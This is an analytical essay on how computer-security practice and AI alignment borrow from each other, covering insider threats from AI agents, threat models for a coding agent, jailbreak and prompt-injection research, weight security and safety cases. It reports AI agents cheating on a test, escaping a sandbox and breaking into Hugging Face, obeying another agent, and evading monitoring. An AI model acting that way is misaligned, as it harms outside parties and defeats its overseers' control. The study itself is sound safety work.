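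Shlegeris writes that security staff at AI companies often expect to treat AI workers as outsiders, who can reach the company's systems only through a small, locked-down set of tools. He suspects this won't last, because an agent that does an engineer's job will need roughly an engineer's access. Security staff would then face the hard parts of both the insider and outsider problems, because AI workers would have as much access as insiders and be as numerous as outsiders. He says he isn't sure that agents will need such wide access, and he offers no measurements.

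A hypothetical company has 200 engineers who each submit five code changes a day, and a colleague spends 20 minutes reviewing each change. Review takes 333 hours a day, about a fifth of the engineers' working time. If 10,000 agents submit changes at the same rate, the company needs more than 2,000 full-time code reviewers.

### What IT practitioners replied

Some of the people who answered Shlegeris run computer systems professionally, and they found his problem less new than he did. The bluntest, a commenter called hmartyb, wrote that AI is a tool like a script or a macro, without an employee's intent. Administrators have always had to trust other administrators, and hmartyb thinks an AI is easier to control than a person because its developer can explicitly enforce its alignment. Another commenter replied that people already tell models not to delete security checks, and the models delete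 them anyway. The record of refusal training supports this reply, and a company can notice that its agent sometimes ignores instructions without believing that the agent has intentions.

A commenter with a background in company IT made the better objection that ordinary separation of roles already covers much of the problem. Large companies often keep administrators out of the systems that record their actions. They could similarly separate the machines that run a model from the tools the model uses. Someone guessed in a separate reply that a company could get at least 80% of its AI's potential benefit with no more than 20% of the access. Another commenter expected commercial pressure to defeat such schemes, since a single agent that does the whole job is cheaper. But human programmers would also work faster with full control of the live database, and most companies still don't give it to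 them.

Agents are even easier to restrict than people in one way. A company could make an agent ask permission separately for each of a thousand database rows, whereas a person would quit if made to work that way.

Other replies don't depend on the model's motives. The most damaging outsiders are often those who steal an insider's password, so security teams follow a rule called "assume breach", which means planning as if someone has already got in. One commenter suggested that if nobody can tell what is going on inside a model, a defender can simply assume that an attacker controls it. The same commenter thought accidents were by far the most common way for insiders to do damage. Companies prevent many accidents by making people wait for a colleague's approval, and employees are careful partly because mistakes embarrass them. Agents act quickly and don't face that embarrassment.

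These replies weaken Shlegeris's first premise, because how much access an agent gets is a choice. But neither side has much evidence, and the 80% and 20% figures are guesses. One commenter who thought role separation would follow from existing practice also doubted that it would stop a very capable misaligned AI. For now, the problem is smaller where an employee gives a task to a coding assistant, reviews the result and submits it under their own name, but it grows when agents submit code themselves.

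Specialists in personnel security, who screen and monitor staff, have found it natural to compare AI to an insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays an organisation's trust by exploiting, or intending to exploit, legitimate access in ways that could cause harm. It argues that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". But *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that security practitioners mostly aren't thinking about AI and AI experts mostly aren't thinking about insiders. It adds that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them, which is a problem for anyone hoping to borrow them.

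### Pope's objection to the security mindset

Some alignment researchers reject borrowing ideas from computer security, at least for training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will almost certainly end humanity, recommends a "security mindset", the habit of looking for every way a plan could fail. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of such a disaster at about 5%, objected to this advice in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023).

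Pope's main reason is that nobody is trying to defeat the training process. A filter that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But if a training method has a 99% chance of giving a model good values, the mathematics of training won't change afterward to make it fail.

Pope accepts that jailbreaks involve adversaries, but he says they are the users rather than the model. ChatGPT, he wrote, doesn't steer ordinary conversations toward ways of breaking its own rules. He argued that torture or starvation could make any person act badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. His test is whether a system moves toward or away from situations that would corrupt it. He concedes that a catastrophic training failure would produce a misaligned AI that is itself an adversary. He thinks developers should avoid creating one, since a method that could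 withstand any hostile intelligence is probably impossible.

Pope also lists ways in which machine learning differs from security and rocketry. For example, engineers can often swap nearby layers of a model with little harm, but they can't swap a rocket's fuel tank for a fin. These differences are a good reason to be wary of loose analogies. His claim that larger models become more robust looks weaker now, because the superhuman Go program lost to an opponent trained with much less compute, and AISI found that more capable models resisted attack only slightly better.

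The other weak point is the scoring. Gleave's group at FAR.AI had warned in the same month that training can push a model to exploit flaws in whatever scores it, even without any malice. Pope advised developers not to reward bad actions, but admitted that this is difficult because they often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward. So Pope and Gleave's group agree on the mechanism, and disagree mainly about how often developers will reward the wrong thing by accident.

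### Misuse and misalignment at Google DeepMind

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks by who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse, the user is the adversary and tells the AI to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. If the AI doesn't know that its action will do harm, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed repair, they call it a mistake. A separate group covers harms that no single person or system causes.

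Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, to include models that have learned a harmful habit and models that training has led to believe a harmful action is good. A model can therefore be an "adversary" in this sense without being hostile or deceptive.

They group risks this way because different precautions help against each, but they expect mixed cases, such as a misaligned AI that could recruit a criminal. They propose two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is training a model that doesn't pursue the wrong aims, which is what Pope wanted. The second is treating the model as an "untrusted insider", with limited access and constant monitoring, because the training may have failed. This is close to Shlegeris's view.

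*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what people ask is also more useful to someone who asks for something terrible. The paper argues that the conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse is avoidable in principle, and recommends work on robustness and good governance alongside alignment.

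### One coding agent and four threat models

Suppose a software company uses an agent that reads bug reports, edits code, runs tests and deploys finished changes to the live product. The company wants to protect the product and its customers' records. It could write at least four threat models for the same agent.

| Element | Hostile user | Planted text | Tampered model | Unintended aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
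| Source of harm | An employee who gives the agent harmful tasks | A stranger who files a bug report | Someone who altered the model before the company got it | Training that rewarded the wrong thing |
| Goal | Copy customer records | Copy customer records | Add a hidden weakness whenever a chosen phrase appears | Make the tests pass by any means available |
| Knowledge | What the agent usually agrees to do | That the agent reads bug reports | The phrase that triggers the behavior | Whatever the agent can read, including the tests |
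| Access | A staff account | Text only | The model before delivery, then only the phrase | Everything the agent can reach |

Some precautions help against all four, and others against only one or two.

| Precaution | Hostile user | Planted text | Tampered model | Unintended aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep customer records out of the agent's reach | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Have someone independent approve each release | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
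| Keep logs that the agent can't edit | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Close suspicious accounts | Helps | No | No | No |
| Separate instructions from data | No | Helps | No | No |
| Check where the model came from | No | No | Helps | No |
| Change what training rewards | Partly | Partly | Uncertain | Helps |

The first three rows support the IT practitioners, because a company that assumes breach would adopt all three without deciding whether a model can have aims. The later rows show why those three are not enough. CaMeL, for example, keeps planted text out of the plan but relies on the model that writes the plan. If that model is the problem, CaMeL offers little protection beyond its policy checks.

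The cause also matters after something goes wrong. If the agent has copied customer records to an outside address, the company might suspend an employee, delete a bug report, install a clean copy of the model or stop using that model, depending on the cause. If it suspends the employee when the model was at fault, the same thing can happen to the next employee.

The threats also call for different tests. A red team can play a hostile employee or file a malicious bug report, but it may never guess the phrase that triggers hidden behavior in a tampered model. To find unintended aims, the team has to assign tasks where cheating would be rewarded, such as a bug that can't be fixed, and see what the agent does.

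### Where the comparison with insiders fails

Suppose each worker at a company has a 1% chance of being untrustworthy. If the workers are 1,000 unrelated people, about ten will be untrustworthy, and the company can expect to catch some of them. If they are 1,000 copies of one model, and the 1% applies to the model, there is a 99% chance that none is untrustworthy and a 1% chance that all are.

The average number of untrustworthy workers is ten in both cases, but using copies of one model removes the usual protection of a second reviewer. If one person writes code and another reviews it, both are untrustworthy one time in 10,000, compared with one time in 100 when a model reviews the work of its own copy. One commenter said that an accountant and an electrician would find it hard to agree on a plan to rob their employer, but much easier if they shared a brain. A different company's model might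 be a better reviewer, although models trained on similar data can share weaknesses, as Vicuna and GPT-3.5 did.

Punishment doesn't work on models as it does on employees, either. A company with 100 programmers can fire one and lose 1% of its staff. If it instead runs 100 copies of one model and finds a fault in one copy, it has to change or withdraw all of them, so it has more reason to tolerate the fault. The company can replace a bad model, but current agents have no wages or freedom to lose, so the prospect of replacement doesn't restrain them the way the prospect of prison restrains an engineer.

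The last difference partly favors the developer. An employer hires adults whose characters have already formed, while a developer shapes a model's aims through training. The developer can also run the same model through thousands of staged temptations and read the reasoning it writes as it works, which no employer can do with staff. But if the training rewards cheating, every copy of the model learns to cheat.

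### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real case occurred in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several of its models reached the internet without permission during internal tests of their hacking ability. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. An experimental model that OpenAI used only for research did most of this.

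The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating. They had also concluded that the grader would check how they got it, so in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, and the extra effort didn't improve their scores.

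Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible for the break-in, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, from the think tank AEI, says that Hugging Face treated the attacker as an unknown outside adversary because that is what it appeared to be. Although the agents had an insider's access at OpenAI, they were ordinary outsiders to Hugging Face, which had to stop them whatever their aims were.

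Most of these details come from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides a partial check on them. Two people from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Shlegeris's Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. They therefore weren't asked to judge how the company had handled earlier signs of trouble.

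### Failed containment or goal-directed behavior

Many security specialists blamed the people who set up the test. In Origo's Hungarian report *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), the researcher Martin Boone said the incident looked like human error and that an isolated test shouldn't be connected to the internet at all. Jake Williams, another security specialist, called it a huge failure of control. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, denied that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

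Others thought the agents' behavior mattered more than the weakness in their containment. Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, which tests AI models for hacking ability. In *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026), he says the models understood that OpenAI didn't want them to break out and hack another company, "but they did it anyway". In WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, the DEF CON prizewinner from CSET, says the incident showed the highest autonomy yet seen in a language model's hacking.

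The two professions didn't divide neatly between these readings. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, attributed the break-in to how developers train models. He said that models consider the consequences of their actions only if someone trains them to, and compared them to a person who robs a bank because they need $10 million by the evening (Gold, 2026, in *What went wrong*). In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi, a blogger who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, blamed a "total lack of oversight".

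The two readings are compatible, because the agents' training led them to try to get out and weak containment made it possible. OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

The evidence for failed containment is strong. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Staff had seen signs of the behavior in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor, faults OpenAI for judging the model's intent only once, at the start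 of the test. He thinks a company should reassess a long task whenever the agent gains new abilities.

But Woodward's answer, that the agent did as it was told, doesn't explain how the behavior began. CyberScoop traces it to May, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet without the files it needed. It looked for them through a system that OpenAI had given it for another purpose. Nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. OpenAI also found that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced the cheating. The models did more of what training had rewarded, which is the mechanism Pope described, but this also shows how easily a developer can reward the wrong thing.

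The agents' written reasoning is evidence about whether they acted "knowingly", in Shah and colleagues' sense. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised. Some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. Another hesitated, then went ahead after a fellow agent told it to. The first case fits DeepMind's definition of misalignment. The last looks more like prompt injection, because one agent accepted orders from another that had no right to give them. The refusals also show that copies of a model don't always act alike, so the all-or-nothing arithmetic above is exaggerated.

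OpenAI's follow-up tests make a fixed hostile aim less plausible, because such an aim should persist when a model's instructions change. When OpenAI reran the hacking test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to compromise its systems could fall more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold drop may still not be enough for a company with many agents. If the company did 10,000 runs a day and one in ten had caused trouble before, the number of bad runs would fall from 1,000 a day to ten.

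### Who answers for a rogue agent

Word choice also affects who gets the blame. WVPE quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, as saying that switching off safeguards was a human decision and that calling the agent autonomous deflects some criticism from OpenAI. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI industry, complained that talk of rogue models distracted from what OpenAI had done (The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026)). Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, compared the incident to a chemical spill, after which people would demand better safeguards from the company responsible.

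By November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who focus on the models' behavior may end up building the company's defense.

That is a good reason to avoid the word "rogue" in a press release, but a weaker reason to leave the model out of a threat model. A company that lists its own agent as a possible adversary accepts responsibility for containing it. Shah and Shlegeris had both published this idea more than a year before the break-in, so a developer can't easily claim that nobody foresaw the danger.

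### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic had similar trouble. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Gold reports that in an earlier test, Anthropic told a model to escape from its test environment, and that it did so and then emailed one of the company's researchers, which it wasn't supposed to be able to do.

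These cases are harder to interpret than the one at OpenAI. If the tests were "misconfigured", at least part of the blame lies with the people who set them up, and a model that escapes because someone asked it to has shown ability more than bad aims. Under DeepMind's definitions, the same break-in could be a mistake or misalignment. An agent that attacks a real company's server because the test wrongly presented it as part of the exercise has made a mistake, but an agent that works out that the server belongs to someone else and carries on is misaligned. The server's owner suffers the same damage either way, but Anthropic would have to fix the test in the first case and both the test and the model's training in the second.

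## Practices each field took from the other

OpenAI drew on both fields when it tightened security on its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company relies on monitoring to notice bad behavior, alignment to make it less likely, and security to limit what a model can reach. OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, reduced permanent access rights and began improving its security logs. Security teams have long used such measures against human intruders, and OpenAI now applies them to models it is training. Other borrowings have been more limited, and in some cases developers have adopted little more than a term.

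### The nine cases side by side

| Case | Attacker | What counted as failure | What people published | Who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 attack papers | A specialist with an open model's weights | Any reasonable attempt at a forbidden request | The method and code, without the full attack strings | Wang's group wanted realistic attackers; Rando's wanted well-defined problems |
| Impossibility proofs | Anyone, with no limit on effort | One forbidden output | Theorems and small experiments | People who think the proofs make safeguards pointless, and engineers who manage "unsolvable" problems |
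| Prompt injection | A stranger who plants text | The agent obeys the stranger | Attacks, designs and test scores | OpenAI trains the model; CaMeL's designers restrict it |
| Twelve broken defenses | An expert who knows the defense | The attack works on a test scenario | Methods and success rates | Nasr's group, and researchers who limit an attacker's queries |
| Classifiers | An amateur who wants a weapon, played by experts | A universal jailbreak | Hours and scores; AISI withheld its code | Anthropic and Willison, over whether partial jailbreaks matter |
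| DEF CON | Any member of the public | A bad answer in 2023; a broken claim in 2024 | Results, without company labels in 2023 | Cattell, and developers who call evaluation "red teaming" |
| Reporting a jailbreak | Anyone who learns of it before the fix | No one fixes the flaw | Often nothing, because of NDAs | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and the developers |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone who could type a short request | A bypassed safeguard, or real help to attackers | Accounts of Amazon's report, but not the report | The US administration, and Anthropic with many security professionals |
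| Hugging Face | OpenAI's own agents | A break-in nobody had authorised | OpenAI's report and a short outside investigation | People who blamed the containment, and people who blamed the training |

In several of these cases, people agreed on what had happened but disagreed about whether it was a failure. For example, nobody disputed that Fable 5 complied with "fix this code".

A person's profession doesn't predict which side they will take. Many security professionals sided with Anthropic over Fable 5, and Carlini, who helped write the GCG paper, later co-wrote the complaint that nobody could measure progress on such attacks.

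Researchers have changed how they publish attacks more than they have changed their arguments. In 2023 Zou's team released code for its GCG attack that anyone could run. By 2026 AISI was withholding the code for its attack on Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic's biology bounty kept jailbreaks secret even after they were fixed. These later attacks got models to answer questions about biological weapons, so there was more reason for caution. But attacks like GCG may still be a problem. In June 2026 Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with them, and thought its classifiers were probably the relevant work.

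### Threat models in safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections it will add if a model has them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires the company to have a threat model before it can claim to meet ASL-3. Anthropic introduced this level of protection with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two kinds of attacker. One has a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, and wants a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other wants to steal the model's weights. Anthropic lists the groups it plans to stop from stealing them, including criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies. It also lists six ways these groups might get in or get the weights out, such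 as stealing an employee's laptop or tampering with software Anthropic gets from other companies.

Anthropic gives less detail about the weapon-maker, because it doesn't want to suggest ideas to anyone. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check whether the safeguards fit the threat. Anthropic does say that its focus on universal jailbreaks drew on advice from biosecurity experts, who thought an amateur would need to consult the model repeatedly. In a companion document, Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a little guidance would be enough.

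Threat modeling transferred in substance here, since the threat model determined what Anthropic built and which gap it admits to leaving. OpenAI had made less progress with some threats. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the abilities OpenAI tracks, which are biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The company was still developing threat models for several others, including three in which the model is the adversary: copying itself without permission, undermining its own safeguards, and deliberately doing badly on tests. The break-in at Hugging Face happened fifteen months later.

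OpenAI has since written a separate framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union, and says it draws on standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The framework applies to OpenAI's released models, but only in some cases to models in internal use, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. If OpenAI weakens this framework, it may have to explain why to a regulator, whereas a company can quietly weaken a voluntary threat model.

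### Guarding the weights

Anthropic copied most of its protection for model weights from computer security. It added more than 100 controls for ASL-3 and credits many of them to "other security-conscious organizations". An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Company computers also block programs that Anthropic hasn't approved.

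Anthropic considers one control more experimental. It limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which works because the weights are so large. If they filled one terabyte, a thief sending out one gigabyte per second would have them all in about 17 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than eleven days, giving the security team that long to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time.

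This control doesn't protect secrets that fit in a short file. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that thieves could take a company's algorithmic discoveries and use them to do harm even if the company never builds a dangerous model.

The bigger gap is that ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic counts employees as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore leaves out the staff best placed to steal the weights, although requiring a second person's approval still makes theft harder for an employee acting alone.

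Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine code changes, mostly small updates to work that someone has already approved. This saves time, but if Claude also wrote the code, it may miss the same problems in review that it missed while writing.

The evidence that these practices work comes mainly from Anthropic. The company reports certificates under several security standards and outside audits that led to "important suggestions". It also says that 5.2% of its staff work in security or related roles, just above the 5% minimum it had anticipated. It adopted ASL-3 before it knew whether Opus 4 needed it, partly to practise. This early adoption is better evidence of a real change than the certificates, since no rule yet required the expense.

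### Incident reports and outside testing

OpenAI changed its systems after its report on Hugging Face, which is one of the things a good security incident report should lead to. It stopped all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let jobs resume one by one under tighter controls, and many had not resumed by mid-August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access. OpenAI also applies the idea of adaptive attacks to its own containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

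OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which a model had taken actions it shouldn't have, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. Software engineers do something similar when they turn a bug into a permanent test. The method has the same weakness as a fixed list of jailbreaks, because a future model may misbehave in ways unlike any past incident.

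AI developers have adopted independent review less fully. OpenAI chose which week METR and Redwood could examine, and it graded the missed actions itself. Ordinary software companies also tend to investigate their own break-ins, so AI developers may have copied this weakness from them.

Outside testing before release has affected at least one decision, Anthropic's choice to turn on ASL-3 for Opus 4. Some external testers reported that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tried, and Anthropic mentions this among its reasons. AISI's work on GPT-5.5 was less conclusive, because AISI couldn't verify the safeguards after OpenAI updated them.

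Neither group of testers could block a release, and a security firm that a company hires to attack its network usually can't either. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute doesn't want to impose requirements on developers, and hopes instead to help them work out practices that could later become formal standards.

### Safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

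Safety cases come from safety engineering, the field that deals with hazards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. As Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, a safety engineer decides which parts of the world belong to the system, specifies the conditions in which it will operate, and argues that its intended use won't cause unacceptable harm. Unlike computer security, safety engineering usually leaves deliberate attacks aside.

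The maker of a train's brakes has to show that they work on wet and icy rails. Ice builds up on the brakes regardless of which one is weakest, but an agent in training may find the weakest part of its containment, as OpenAI's agents did. If it leaves the test environment, it also leaves the conditions that the engineers' argument covers. Long thinks applying this kind of engineering to very capable AI runs into unsolved scientific questions, which theorists of agency are already studying.

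OpenAI's guidelines borrow from all three fields. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they tell developers to:

- avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and hide its written reasoning from the automated graders so that it doesn't learn to disguise that reasoning
- attack the sandbox with partly trained copies of the model
- store records of what agents did where no one can alter them
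- pause a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alarm

The guidelines cover only this stage of training, so a developer would need a separate argument for releasing the model or using it internally.

The argument is hard to complete. Suppose a company wants to claim that no agent will reach the internet during a training run. It has its best models attempt an escape 3,000 times, and every attempt fails. At 95% confidence, the true escape rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the run contains a million tasks and the agents try equally hard on each, the test result is compatible with up to 1,000 escapes. The model may also get better at escaping as training continues, so a test on an early version is weaker evidence about a later one.

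OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as aircraft safety cases will be hard. By 18 November it said it had introduced them, along with a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. The company's advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wrote that the guidelines would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out, though perhaps still not enough. Westover, who is more pessimistic, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. In his view, reviewers would have to rely on loose judgment under heavy commercial pressure, and companies would carry on as before with the reviewers' approval.

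Westover mainly criticizes a scheme that blocks dangerous releases, which he compares to braking only when the car is near the cliff. OpenAI's proposal avoids part of that objection because it applies during training. But Westover expects the scheme to fail even with third-party auditors who he assumes can halt a company, and a committee inside the company is less independent than they are. For now, OpenAI has adopted several useful practices under a name that implies more than it can yet prove. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, and it could decide what a safety case must contain.

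### What security researchers took from alignment

Researchers worried about advanced AI made it a routine part of releasing a model to test how much the model would help someone build a weapon, and developers tied the results to thresholds. A browser company tests whether attackers can break its browser, but it doesn't normally test how much the browser would help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic and OpenAI both base their thresholds on what a model adds to what people can already do. Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 is a model that could "significantly assist" people with basic technical training in making or using one of these weapons. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards before release when a model reaches "High" capability, meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. At "Critical", a model could open up new routes, and some safeguards must be in place during development.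 OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new".

Anthropic uses uplift, meaning how much a model would add to someone's ability to do harm, to choose which thieves to defend against. ASL-3 leaves out states that target the company specifically, because Anthropic expects further testing to confirm that the model would give them little uplift. A bank, by contrast, would guard against a burglar even if he were already rich. Anthropic's reasoning depends on the state keeping the weights to itself, since it could pass them to a group that would gain much more.

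Security professionals now use the concept of uplift too, as they did in their letter about Fable 5. They didn't necessarily learn it from alignment researchers, because network defenders have always had to ask what attackers can already do. Setting a limit in advance and measuring a product against it before release is newer.

Security practitioners show less sign of having taken up the alignment question of what training has taught a system to pursue. The NCSC's 2025 advice on prompt injection is to limit what a model can do, whatever its aims. RUSI's commentary found that most security practitioners weren't thinking about AI as an insider. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared at a leading security conference in 2026, is about attacks by people. However, OWASP's December 2025 list of the ten main risks for AI agents includes "rogue agents" that depart from their intended purpose.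 A company that buys a model can't change how it was trained, so even a security team that takes this risk seriously will mostly respond with limits and monitoring.

### The AI Safety Institute's new name

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the government was renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's work.

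Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, and that seems to have been right for its testing of safeguards. AISI went on to break the safeguards of each new model it tested. In October 2026 it said it had three years of experience in testing AI, counting its time under both names. It also warned that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, a concern that fits both names.

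Birtwistle objected to the institute giving up its work on bias. Members of the public had looked for bias, among other problems, at DEF CON in 2023. Bias can harm a person without any attacker, so if "security" means protection from hostile people, it does not cover a chatbot that treats one group worse than another.

### Carlini at Anthropic and MATS

In March 2025, a month after the renaming, Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he explains that he had spent seven years at Google and found it harder and harder to get papers approved. He believes research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and he thought DeepMind's leaders disagreed. He had considered starting a security nonprofit or becoming a professor, but wanted to influence the design of large models before their release. He committed to Anthropic for only one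 year.

He moved to Anthropic because its staff seemed to agree with him about publishing. They told him that the company kept its product work private but shared its safety research, since every developer needed it. He still didn't share the most urgent fears about AI. He wrote that he didn't expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, though he was very uncertain and thought other people should be too. He also didn't trust the company completely. The secrecy terms of Anthropic's biology bounty fit badly with openness by default, although he was writing about the company's own research rather than about reports from outsiders.

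Carlini also mentors for MATS, a program that trains people to do alignment research. MATS's *Anthropic* lists him beside researchers who study deceptive models and ways to control them. The projects on offer include attacks on machine learning, tests of hacking ability and studies of attacks already possible in the real world. MATS's *Nicholas Carlini* describes his work as studying "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models".

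One well-known mentor can't show how far the field has changed, but MATS also recruits directly for security skills. Another of its research groups wants applicants who are excited about security engineering and requires some experience in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. Applicants must also be willing to choose a project that will be useful within a year over a more impressive one.
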